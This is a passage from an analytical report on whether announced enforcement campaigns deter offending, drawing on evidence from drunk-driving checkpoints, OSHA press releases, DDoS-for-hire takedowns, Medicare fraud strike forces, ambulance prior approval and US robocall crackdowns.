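| Roughly the truth, from long experience | No | 21 days | 75% | 90% |

The announcement helps because drivers avoid the favorite road as soon as they hear about it. Police can then put more of their checkpoints on roads where drivers don't expect them. Without an announcement, the campaign has to be long, because drivers in Rajasthan initially expected a crackdown to last only about three days. Drivers who are used to longer campaigns stay sober for longer after encountering a single checkpoint, so the police mainly need to show as many people as possible that the campaign has begun.

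In the simulation, drunk driving stops completely if drivers with that experience also hear an announcement and the campaign lasts more than 31 days. Duflo and colleagues concede that this pushes the model quite far from its original setting. The result also depends on the police doing what they announce. If announcements alone were so effective, the police would be tempted to make them without following through, and drivers would come to expect this.

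Fraud sellers choose among scripts, products and payment methods, much as drivers choose among roads. A sweep that names one scheme and leads sellers to think the others are safe resembles a fixed checkpoint. If sellers can switch easily, the Rajasthan results support announcing that enforcement has started and then bringing cases against several kinds of scheme, including some that sellers thought nobody was watching.

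### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Rajasthan trial varied the checkpoints themselves, so it can't show what publicity does on its own. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, separated publicity from enforcement using a rule at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009, OSHA's national office told its regions to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Two factories with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 had probably behaved about equally badly and paid about the same, but where the cutoff was $40,000, only the second got a press release. OSHA did not tell the public about the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to aim for penalties just below it.

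OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. The working paper, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in a region that already used a $40,000 cutoff. OSHA fined the plant $73,275, and the local paper ran the story the same day, including the missing guardrails and improper wiring. Other employers in the area could read what inspectors had objected to and the size of the fine.

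Johnson then looked at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of the violator. After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at these neighbors, a drop of 73 percent. The neighbors also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, so they had apparently become safer and not just better at paperwork. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by between 28 and 48 percent, so publicity about a neighbor's penalty seems to have improved compliance more than an inspection does.

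Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is high partly because an inspection mainly affects one workplace, while a news story can reach all the similar ones nearby. The estimate is also sensitive to assumptions, since the 2017 version reported the same 73 percent drop but put the equivalent at "at least 40" inspections, which Johnson described as conservative. Either figure would make press releases an efficient tool for an agency that inspects less than 1 percent of the workplaces it regulates each year. But the method compares cases close to the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publicizing a $2,000 penalty or a $10 million one.

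Johnson's evidence suggests that the neighbors improved because managers feared how workers would respond to similar news about their own employer. It gives less support to two other explanations, that managers concluded OSHA was more active or stricter than they had thought, or that the story reminded them of the rules. Workers who learn of a hazard can quit, demand higher pay or insist on repairs, and they have more leverage where unions are strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that require workers to pay union fees. On both measures, press releases led to large improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. The effect was also larger where local outlets covered the story, according to *Regulation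 by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

If employers had mainly feared the inspectors, those in areas with weak unions should have improved too, because OSHA can also fine them. The two fears overlap somewhat, though, because a worker's complaint can trigger an inspection, and workers may complain more readily when a union can protect them. Fear of the regulator may matter more in other areas of regulation. The working paper cites research on pollution in which a fine led to a substantial fall in violations across the state, but inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants.

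Johnson's result is discouraging for efforts to deter offenders who have no public name. A press release could influence a poultry plant because its workers and neighbors knew it by name and could put pressure on it. Someone who sells fake investments under an alias has no staff to demand better conduct and no reputation to protect, and can replace the alias within minutes. News of another seller's arrest could still raise the perceived risk of prosecution, but the same kind of news produced no measurable improvement where employers had little to fear except the regulator.

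### Warnings and takedowns in the market for online attacks

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Their operators usually hide who they are but trade under brand names that customers recognize. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and the customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game. Many of them wrongly believe that this is legal or that nobody enforces the law.

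From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for attack services that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. *Assessing the Aftermath* describes an earlier evaluation, which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The apparent effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped. Several European countries later copied the idea, with mixed short-term results.

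The evaluators compared countries and did not randomize who saw the warnings, so some other change in Britain could have contributed. Still, the timing fits the campaign well. The warnings reached people as they were about to buy, which a press release seldom does. The campaign probably also had to run continuously, because a teenager who first searched for a booter in August would never have seen the advertisements from the spring.

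In December 2018, US authorities seized 15 booter domains. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, measured the effect using traffic records from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. They had earlier bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. Booters typically send small forged requests to misconfigured servers, called reflectors, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Traffic to the reflectors dropped immediately after the seizures, but the researchers found no significant effect on the traffic reaching victims or on the number of attacks. One seized booter soon returned under a new domain.

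Another study of the same seizures found that attacks fell significantly for a few weeks, so the measured effect depends partly on where researchers measure it. It also found that the seized booters' customers moved to the large surviving ones.

Police planned a broader campaign for December 2022. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of all booters in operation, and US authorities charged six people. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned visitors after they registered, and it again bought search advertisements with the Dutch police. In May 2023, the FBI seized another 13 domains, mostly from booters that had come back.

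Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, and half of the other 25 were back within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, typically in less than two days. Operators who had already been through one seizure had become faster at setting up a new domain.

Seized sites that returned under new domains attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than they had under the old ones, even though most kept nearly the same name. A brand can evidently matter even when the offender's identity is secret, because customers need to find the site and trust it with their money. The drop in visits doesn't show that customers were afraid, however. Some probably failed to find the new address, and others had gone elsewhere. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so they already knew of alternatives. Others apparently hadn't noticed the takedown,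 since their software was still sending attack orders to seized sites months later.

*Assessing the Aftermath* puts the fall in attacks after the December 2022 seizures at 20 to 40 percent and its duration at about six weeks at most. The estimate combines four sets of data. Two come from decoy servers that look like reflectors and record attempts to misuse them, one comes from the customers of the security company Netscout, and one consists of the totals that booters advertise on their own websites. The researchers fitted a regression that allows for trends and seasons. A coefficient b in this regression corresponds to a proportional change of e^b − 1, so the coefficient of −0.499 for the Hopscotch decoy servers means a fall of 39 percent. The same calculation gives these results:

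| Data | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Change linked to the seizures | Change at Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

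The last column is a reason for caution, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Police like to act just before then because gamers buy more attacks during the holidays. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. But all four datasets showed a significant drop only after the seizures. In Netscout's data, that drop was also limited to the types of attack that booters typically sell, whereas other types had fallen too a year earlier. The seizures probably reduced attacks, but the 20 to 40 percent figure is best read as an upper limit.

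The seizures of May 2023 had no significant effect in any of the four datasets. The less committed operators had already left, and those who remained knew how to recover. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. Small new sites replaced much of the rest.

Some operators and users seem to have been deterred. A few booters closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first seizures. Afterward, one operator wrote that the business had become too risky because more police action was coming, and another put the source code up for sale. On Hack Forums, a large forum for amateur hackers, users expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the British police as incompetent, and fewer of them claimed that booters were legal. There were few such posts, though, and a burst of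 posts about the FBI two weeks after the seizures was mostly about other news. The perceived risk of arrest seems to have risen in this community and stayed higher, but the number of attacks returned to its old level within six weeks.

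## Did the health care fraud takedowns reduce fraud?

Medicare has a record of every bill it receives, whereas nobody can count every attack that booters sell, so health care is one of the best places to measure how years of enforcement affect fraud. Economists have found that enforcement often reduces suspicious billing, sometimes by a fifth or more, but that lawsuits and prosecutions work much better on hospitals than on small companies. None of their studies isolates the effect of the yearly takedown announcement.

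### Strike forces and national takedowns

The Justice Department started its first Medicare Fraud Strike Force in South Florida in March 2007. A strike force is a standing team of prosecutors, investigators and analysts from several agencies who work on an area with suspicious billing. The Florida team first pursued sellers of medical equipment, then turned in 2009 to home health care, in which nurses, therapists and aides visit patients who have trouble leaving home. By June 2025, strike forces covered 27 federal court districts and had charged more than 5,400 defendants, who had billed insurers more than $27 billion, according to *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

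The national takedowns combine strike force cases with cases from other prosecutors. In 2016, nine years after the first strike force arrived in the Southern District of Florida, the district still accounted for 100 of the 301 arrests (AJMC, *5 things to know about the healthcare fraud takedown*). Fraud may have persisted around Miami, or prosecutors may have filed the most cases where they had the most staff.

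In the 2025 takedown, prosecutors charged 324 defendants over $14.6 billion in alleged false claims, more than double the previous record. In June 2026, they charged 455 defendants, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion. In a smaller round in October 2026, they charged 15 people over schemes that allegedly took in $2 billion, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 15 suspects in multiple alleged insurance, Medicare fraud schemes* (2026).

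The drop from $14.6 billion to $6.5 billion is poor evidence of deterrence, because a single scheme made up most of each total. In 2025, prosecutors charged 19 people in Operation Gold Rush, an investigation of a group that allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to bill Medicare $10.6 billion for catheters and other equipment.

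The group allegedly continued, submitting another $3.7 billion in false claims for equipment it never provided, according to the 2026 announcement published by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Its members had surely heard about the 2025 takedown, since their own associates were named in it. If the charge is true, neither the publicity nor a dozen arrests stopped them. But an international crime ring is probably among the hardest groups to deter, so this case doesn't show how a clinic owner in Ohio would react.

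### Faked consent and payments stopped early

Investigators had more success keeping the money from the group. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion on the Gold Rush claims, but analysts noticed the abnormal billing and officials held back all but about $41 million. Private insurers that supplement Medicare paid about $900 million on claims from the same scheme. By the time of the takedown, investigators had seized only $27.7 million of the proceeds. Stopping the Medicare payments protected about 160 times as much money as seizing assets afterward.

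Medicare did much worse in a case that allegedly involved AI. Prosecutors in Chicago charged five people over a scheme involving a call center in Pakistan, which allegedly obtained patients' Medicare numbers through theft and deception. Laboratories and equipment companies then billed for Covid-19 test kits, genetic tests and other products that patients had not requested, did not need or never received. The call center was supposed to get patients' consent by phone, but for the test kits, the defendants sometimes used AI to fake that consent, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois (*National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals*). Medicare and private Medicare plans paid about $418 million of the $703 million billed, and the government seized about $44.7 million.

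*United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2026) describes a similar case from the 2026 takedown. Prosecutors alleged that a man sold patients' information to laboratories and helped supply them with fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive test kits. The source of the recordings had allegedly told him they were AI-generated. Medicare paid about $240 million in less than six months. This case doesn't show that the 2025 charges failed to deter fraud, because billing for free Covid-19 tests probably dates from the pandemic, before those charges were announced.

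Medicare paid 59 percent of the money billed in the first consent case and 70 percent in the second, but less than 1 percent of the Gold Rush claims. One likely reason is that a flood of bills for urinary catheters stands out more than a surge in Covid-19 tests during a pandemic. The recordings also show that checks are weak when they rely on evidence from the seller, because a voice generator can cheaply fake thousands of conversations that would once have required actors.

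Officials increasingly present early detection as part of the takedown. In the months before the 2025 announcement, CMS suspended or revoked the billing privileges of 205 providers. In 2026, it announced 1,079 suspensions and 1,403 revocations. Analysts helped prosecutors find an Illinois company that allegedly billed Medicaid for 500 or more hours of counseling a day, more than its staff could have provided even if they worked around the clock. Prosecutors opened an investigation within five days of the analysts' review, and agents arrested the defendant less than seven months later.

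In August 2026, CMS said it had blocked or recovered more than $1.6 billion in suspect laboratory payments since January 2025, and it credited AI-assisted detection and action against hundreds of providers, according to News Talk 550 KFYI's *Trump Administration Blocks $1.6 Billion in Suspect Medicare Lab Payments* (2026). These are the agency's own figures, and some of the blocked bills may turn out to be legitimate.

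### What strike forces did to home health care

Like police crackdowns, strike forces go where the problem seems to be growing, which makes their effect hard to measure. In Miami-Dade County, home health spending per Medicare patient quadrupled between 2002 and 2008. Even if spending kept rising after a strike force arrived, the strike force might have slowed the increase.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Overlapping Policy Interventions*, using Medicare records from 2004 to 2019. They studied strike forces alongside moratoria, which banned new home health agencies in certain areas. CMS introduced the first moratoria in 2013 around cities such as Miami and Chicago, and extended them in 2016 to all of Florida, Texas, Illinois and Michigan.

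For each affected county, the economists estimated how spending had grown in the five years before its first strike force or ban:

ln(y) = county level + national year effect + γ ln(r)

Here y is home health spending per Medicare enrollee, r is the year number, which runs from 2 to 6 over this period, and γ is the county's own growth rate. They extended the curve into later years to predict spending without the policy. The estimated effect is the gap between predicted and actual spending.

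The estimated effect depends heavily on the shape of the curve used to predict spending. Suppose spending in a county rose by 39 percent in the four years before a strike force arrived and then stayed flat for four years, with no national trend. If growth had continued at the same rate, spending would have risen by another 39 percent, so the strike force would appear to have cut it by 28 percent. With the logarithm of r, predicted growth slows down, so spending would have risen by only another 17 percent and the implied cut is 14 percent. Einav and colleagues chose the logarithm to be conservative, since it seemed implausible that the boom would have gone on forever.

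They estimated these average effects (the ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals):

| Home health care in the county | After a strike force | After a ban on new agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per enrollee | −9% (−3 to −15) | −22% (−9 to −35) |
| Visits per enrollee | −14% (−8 to −20) | −15% (−2 to −28) |
| Share of enrollees receiving any care | No measurable change | −13% (−3 to −23) |

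The estimates held up when the economists matched affected counties with others that had grown equally fast, and when they left out one strike force district at a time, including Miami. The ban appears to have cut payments more than the strike forces did, but the ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The economists calculated that officials could have increased the total reduction by about 20 percent by distributing the two policies better among the areas that received at least one.

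Strike forces were already well targeted at fraud. In a follow-up, *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) classed an agency as fraudulent if a strike force had prosecuted it. They trained a machine learning model on prosecutions in nine districts, then used it to estimate how likely each agency in the other 85 districts would have been to face prosecution if a strike force had operated there. In 2008, the nine districts had 40 percent of home health spending but 65 percent of fraudulent home health spending. Nationally, fraudulent agencies billed about $520 million, or 3.4 percent of home health spending. These figures imply a share of about 5.5 percent in the nine districts and 2 percent elsewhere.

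The model learned to identify fraud from the cases that strike forces chose to bring, so it may miss types of fraud that were common only in districts without strike forces. If it does, the targeting was less precise than it seems.

### How much of the fall was fear?

The 9 percent mixes deterrence with incapacitation and disruption, because a strike force also convicts owners, closes agencies and seizes bank accounts.

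The result fits more than one explanation. Strike forces reduced the number of visits but not the share of people receiving care. Patients of closed agencies may have moved to honest ones that visited less often, which would have been easy because the average zip code had five to seven agencies. Or frightened agencies may have kept their patients and stopped padding the bills. The reduction also grew over several years, which looks more like the effect of accumulating convictions and closures than of a frightening announcement, although news of a strike force may take time to spread.

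Comparing the two studies suggests that fear played some part. If the prosecuted agencies billed about 5.5 percent of spending, eliminating all of their billing would cut payments by only that much. The estimated fall is 9 percent, so agencies that escaped prosecution may have cut their billing too. The evidence is thin, because the two studies cover somewhat different districts and years, and the range for the 9 percent estimate extends down to 3 percent. The prosecuted agencies might also have grown faster than the rest if nobody had stopped them, which could explain some of the gap.

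Another policy may account for part of the reduction. In 2010, Medicare capped the extra payments agencies could collect for unusually expensive patients. The cap applied nationwide, but it presumably hurt agencies most in places with a lot of abuse, where strike forces also went. The economists subtracted the average national trend, but that wouldn't fully remove the effect of a change that hit some counties harder than others.

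Because the study subtracts the national trend, it also can't measure the effect of a national press conference. A takedown announcement reaches counties with and without a strike force. If it reduced fraud equally everywhere, the reduction would be part of the national trend and the estimated effect would be zero. The 9 percent is therefore the effect of having a strike force nearby, excluding any nationwide effect of the announcements.

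The ban on new agencies was a structural measure that didn't depend on publicity or fear, because CMS refused to admit new firms to Medicare. It also kept out honest entrepreneurs. As the share of people receiving care fell, some who needed it may have gone without. Einav and colleagues found no clear sign that either policy pushed patients into nursing homes, but their data could have missed a modest shift. They followed only home health care, so they also would not have noticed if fraudulent owners had moved to another type of care.

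### Hospitals and doctors often did respond

Medicare billing for heart defibrillators, which surgeons implant to prevent cardiac arrest, provides better evidence that enforcement changes the behavior of people who escape punishment. Medicare's rules generally bar payment for a defibrillator implanted within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, because trials found no survival benefit in such patients. Hospitals billed for these implants anyway, and Medicare paid. Two consultants who noticed this sued on the government's behalf in 2008. The Justice Department began requesting hospital records in March 2010 and eventually settled with nearly 500 hospitals for $280 million.

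*Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* (Howard and McCarthy, 2020) examined every such implant operation in Florida. It compared the suspect implants with those in patients whose implants Medicare clearly covered and investigators had ignored. By 2016, the number of suspect implants was 22 percent lower than this comparison predicted. Some hospitals had merely waited until the 90 days were over, but Howard and McCarthy counted all implants within 180 days, so short delays don't explain the decline.

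The decline was 28 percent at hospitals that settled and 20 percent at those that never did, which suggests general deterrence. It also lasted, even though hospitals could tell by 2015 that the investigation was over. Howard and McCarthy estimate the savings at $2.7 billion over ten years, nearly ten times the value of the settlements.

Fear of prosecution may not fully explain the decline. The decline was larger among patients without Medicare (28 percent) than among Medicare patients (18 percent), although the law behind the investigation covers only claims on the government. One hospital that settled for $4.9 million agreed to have doctors complete a checklist before each implant, and a checklist or a reminder of the medical evidence can change how a doctor treats all patients. Hospitals also learned of the investigation through requests for records years before the settlements, so this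 case does not test the effect of a sudden public announcement.

Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, studied lawsuits that accused 205 hospitals in eight chains of admitting emergency patients unnecessarily. They found that the lawsuits lowered admission rates at these hospitals by 3.6 percentage points, or almost a tenth. Mortality did not rise, so the hospitals don't seem to have turned away people who needed a bed. The economists estimated that Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years. Because the estimate concerns the accused hospitals, it is evidence of specific deterrence.

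Audits can have a similar effect without any accusation of fraud. Shi (2021) found that Medicare's audits of hospital admissions saved money mostly by deterring later admissions. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $216 on compliance, partly on technology to check whether patients needed admission.

Many of the large hospital cases begin with whistleblowers, who can sue under the False Claims Act and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied four groups of these lawsuits. They produced $1.9 billion in settlements and an estimated $18.9 billion in savings over five years, but the results varied enormously:

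| Alleged practice | Settlements | Estimated savings | Savings per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating extra payments for costly hospital stays | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.90 |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.10 |
| Admitting spine surgery patients who could have gone home | $214 million | $281 million | $1.30 |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.10 |

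Without the first group, the savings would be about $1.50 per dollar of settlement. Leder-Luis calls the savings "specific deterrence" because they concern the same type of billing as the lawsuits. But some of the savings came from other providers that billed in the same way, which is usually called general deterrence.

News of punishment may influence people most when it concerns a colleague. Chen, Shin and Jena (2019), in *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes*, identified doctors whose billing suggested possible fraud and who worked in the same organization as a doctor whom the government later barred from Medicare. These doctors' claims and charges began to fall when prosecutors indicted the colleague, well before the ban took effect. The response was strongest in large organizations. The doctors may have been afraid, or managers may have begun to check everyone's bills.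 Either way, people responded to an indictment in their own workplace, which is much harder to ignore than a takedown total announced in Washington.

*Should We Do More To Police Medicaid Fraud?* (2019) found that when states gave their Medicaid fraud units more money, investigations, convictions and recoveries rose substantially, but hospitals did not substantially change how intensively they treated conditions prone to fraud. A takedown with a record number of defendants may likewise have little effect on billing.

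### Why ambulance companies kept cheating

The clearest comparison of enforcement with a structural measure concerns ambulance rides to dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't travel safely by other means. In the early 2000s, organized crime groups in Philadelphia noticed that hardly anyone checked this. According to *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026), they offered patients free rides, then coffee and cash. A round trip brought in about $500, or $78,000 a year for a patient who needed dialysis three times a week.

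The government brought 43 criminal cases in 16 districts and 26 civil cases in 18 districts. In December 2014, Medicare also began to require approval before it would pay for regular ambulance rides, at first only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. *Ambulance Taxis*, in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes a study in which Eliason, League and colleagues used the different starting dates to compare the three approaches. Prior approval cut spending by 68 percent almost immediately. Criminal cases cut it by about 20 percent, and civil cases had no measurable effect. Patients did not miss more dialysis, go to the hospital more often or die at a higher rate after the approval rule began, so most of the lost rides were probably unnecessary.

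Becker's rule explains the difference well. Prosecutors pursued only about 100 of some 3,000 ambulance companies, or one in 30. At those odds, a penalty deters only if it is more than 30 times the gain. A company that made $1 million from false claims would have to expect to lose over $30 million, but many of these firms owned little more than an ambulance. Defendants often paid back less than half of what courts ordered, since a small company can dissolve and leave the debt unpaid. A criminal case can at least put the owner in prison, which is probably why criminal cases had some effect and civil ones didn't.

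Prior approval reduces what companies can gain from fraud instead of increasing the penalty. If Medicare rejects an unnecessary ride before paying for it, the company earns nothing and the government has no money to recover. The rule also applies to all 3,000 companies, whereas suing them all would cost the government about $750 million, at about $250,000 per lawsuit. Eliason and colleagues calculated that a nationwide approval requirement from 2003 onward would have saved about $4.8 billion and cost less than $30 million a year.

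A hospital has buildings, a license and a large legitimate business, so it can pay a $10 million settlement and will still be there when the next investigator arrives. Its staff include potential whistleblowers, and its managers can order doctors to change their practice. An ambulance company, by contrast, can close and reopen, sometimes under a relative's name. Banning new home health agencies may have worked so well partly because it made reopening harder.

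Leder-Luis therefore recommends civil lawsuits against large firms, and payment controls where fraud is spread among many small firms. The US government now uses payment controls on a large scale. In the six months to September 2026, it suspended payments to more than 1,000 hospices, many of which had suspicious records, such as patients who never died. Leder-Luis reported estimated savings of more than $1.5 billion a year, but was by then a deputy director of the White House anti-fraud task force. No independent study has yet measured the effect.

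Sometimes the simplest way to control fraud is to lower the price. A company that sold skin substitutes for wounds charged up to $1,450 per square centimeter and allegedly let marketers and medical providers keep $500 to $600 of it. In 2025, courts sentenced two people in the scheme to 14 and 15.5 years. In January 2026, Medicare cut its payment to $127 per square centimeter, which was too little to fund kickbacks of that size, whether or not anyone in the trade had heard about the sentences.

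## Did enforcement campaigns reduce robocalls and spam?

Illegal robocalls and spam email have both fallen sharply at times, but the clearest drops came when phone companies, internet providers or banks stopped serving the offenders. Announced sweeps have a much weaker record. A robocaller can close one firm, open another and leave the fines unpaid.

A robocall is a phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminder that a prescription is ready. Sales robocalls are generally illegal in the United States unless the recipient has given written permission.

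### The announced campaigns

In July 2023, the FTC announced Operation Stop Scam Calls, in which 48 federal and 54 state agencies had brought more than 180 enforcement actions and other initiatives. The FTC later called it the largest crackdown on illegal telemarketing in its history. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the announcement came at the end of about a year of enforcement. Many of the targets therefore already knew about the actions against them, though others in the trade may not have.

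The attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia started Operation Robocall Roundup on August 7, 2025. They sent warning letters to 37 phone companies that they suspected of letting illegal robocalls through (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison launches Operation Robocall Roundup*, 2025). They also warned 99 other companies that accepted calls from those 37, according to *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). In the second phase, on December 3, the task force sent letters to four much larger providers, Inteliquent, Bandwidth, Lumen and Peerless (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday*, 2025). The letters told them to stop routing millions of suspected illegal calls (State AG Report, *AGs Call Out Major Providers in Ongoing Robocall Crackdown*).

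The Roundup was a mild sweep because it used warning letters, which impose no penalty. But it targeted the companies that carry the calls and earn money from them. These companies have known addresses, so they are much easier to find than the people who record the messages.

In 2026, officials concentrated on rules for phone companies. The FCC considered a scorecard of how well each company tackles illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). If the FCC published the scores, they might work like OSHA's press releases, by embarrassing companies that customers know by name. Attorneys general also asked the FCC to make phone companies vet their business partners (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). On November 19, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone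 numbers, partly to prevent scam calls and partly to prevent espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). It is too early to measure the vote's effect.

### Complaints fell before the big announcement

People can report unwanted calls to the FTC, which publishes the totals for each fiscal year ending on September 30. These figures come from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025):

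| Fiscal year | All complaints | About robocalls | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | Largest phone companies must start to authenticate caller ID (June) |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | FCC orders phone companies to block car-warranty calls (July) |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | Operation Stop Scam Calls (July) |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | FCC rules that AI voices fall under robocall law (February) |
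| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | FCC cuts off 1,388 phone companies; Operation Robocall Roundup begins (August) |

When the FTC released the 2024 figures, it reported that complaints had dropped by more than half since 2021 and described Operation Stop Scam Calls as part of its strategy. But complaints had already fallen by 2.89 million by the end of September 2023, only about ten weeks after the FTC announced the operation. They fell by only 33,000 over the next year, then rose by 26 percent the year after. The announcement can therefore explain almost none of the decline, though the investigations behind the sweep may have contributed, since they had been under way for about a year before it.

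Complaints are also an imperfect measure of calls. The FTC does not verify them, and people may stop reporting calls if reporting seems pointless or an app blocks the calls. In its release on the 2025 figures, the FTC wrote that unwanted calls remained about 48 percent lower than in 2021, but that figure is for complaints.

The most widely cited count of robocalls comes from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. YouMail counts the robocalls that try to reach its millions of users and estimates the national total from them (Enterprise Security Tech). By its estimate, Americans have received between 50 and 55 billion robocalls a year for five years, including 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025 (Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). So complaints fell by about half while the number of robocalls barely changed.

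YouMail's total includes legal calls such as appointment reminders, so it could hide a change in illegal ones. Scam and telemarketing calls made up about 57 percent of the total in the first nine months of 2025. They averaged 2.56 billion a month, up by a fifth from 2.14 billion in 2024, while the overall total was flat. YouMail's count also leaves out scam calls made by live people, and it does not measure how much money victims lose.

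Murray and colleagues report that scam texts nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 as scammers moved from calls to texts, which have fewer rules. If so, complaints about calls fell partly because scammers switched to texting. The average phone scam victim also lost more each year, from $3,172 in the first half of 2024 to $3,690 in the first half of 2025 and $3,973 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure comes from WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

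The timing of Operation Robocall Roundup is no better evidence that enforcement reduced robocalls than the timing of the FTC's sweep. Robocalls peaked in April 2025 and then fell for seven months in a row, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025* (2025). The decline began more than three months before the first letters went out. In December, when the second phase began, calls rose 6.4 percent to 4.1 billion.

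Robocall volume was lower the following winter, and by the end of June 2026 it was running about 13 percent below the previous year, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). But it was rising again, and in July Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls, the most in a year and about as many as in July 2025, the month before the Roundup started (ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026)).

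National totals can't show whether the letters worked, because nobody knows what the totals would have been without them. A better test would compare illegal traffic through the 37 warned companies with illegal traffic through similar companies that received no letter. Investigators already trace suspicious calls back to the company where they entered the network, so the data should exist.

### Signing calls and cutting off phone companies

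Robocallers often fake the number on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing, so a call from abroad may seem to come from a neighbor or a bank. To make spoofing harder, Congress passed a law in 2019 that requires phone companies to authenticate caller ID with a system called STIR/SHAKEN.

The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with a grade for how sure the company is that the caller may use the displayed number. The highest grade, A, means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to the number. B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right, and C means it knows only where the call entered its network. Other companies pass the signature along, and the last one checks it before deciding whether to connect the call, label it as spam or block it.

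The largest companies had to begin in mid-2021, and smaller ones followed in stages until the end of 2023. Unwanted calls fell during this period. Alex Quilici, YouMail's chief executive, credited both the law and the crackdowns. Because the two ran at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Unwanted calls began to climb again in late 2023. Quilici said scammers had found loopholes in the law, and shady telemarketers had realized that the authorities mostly pursued fraud and the worst offenders. This is one executive's opinion, but drivers in Rajasthan responded similarly to fixed checkpoints.

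The loopholes are large. In September 2025, only 44 percent of the 9,242 phone companies in the FCC's database reported having fully installed the system, down from 47 percent a year earlier. In 2025, 85 percent of traffic between the biggest carriers carried a signature, but only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones did, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, which summarizes data from the call-analysis company TNS.

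Calls with a valid signature, even those with an A grade, can also mislead people because callers can rent phone numbers for temporary use, as consumer advocates at NCLC (2026) told the FCC. TNS (2026) likewise concluded that authentication alone cannot stop scams that keep changing.

Deterrence may partly explain the drop from 47 to 44 percent. In January 2025, the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for false information in the database, and some companies then changed their status from "complete" to "no implementation". Murray and colleagues suggest the penalty might explain these changes. If they are right, fear of the penalty led identifiable companies with assets to report more truthfully, though the more truthful reports did not stop any calls.

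The FCC can also impose a stronger penalty by removing a company from the database. No other phone company may then accept calls directly from it, which more or less puts it out of business. The FCC removed one company in 2022 and 14 in 2024. It then warned 2,411 companies about deficient filings and, in August 2025, removed 1,388 of them, probably about one in eight of all listed companies.

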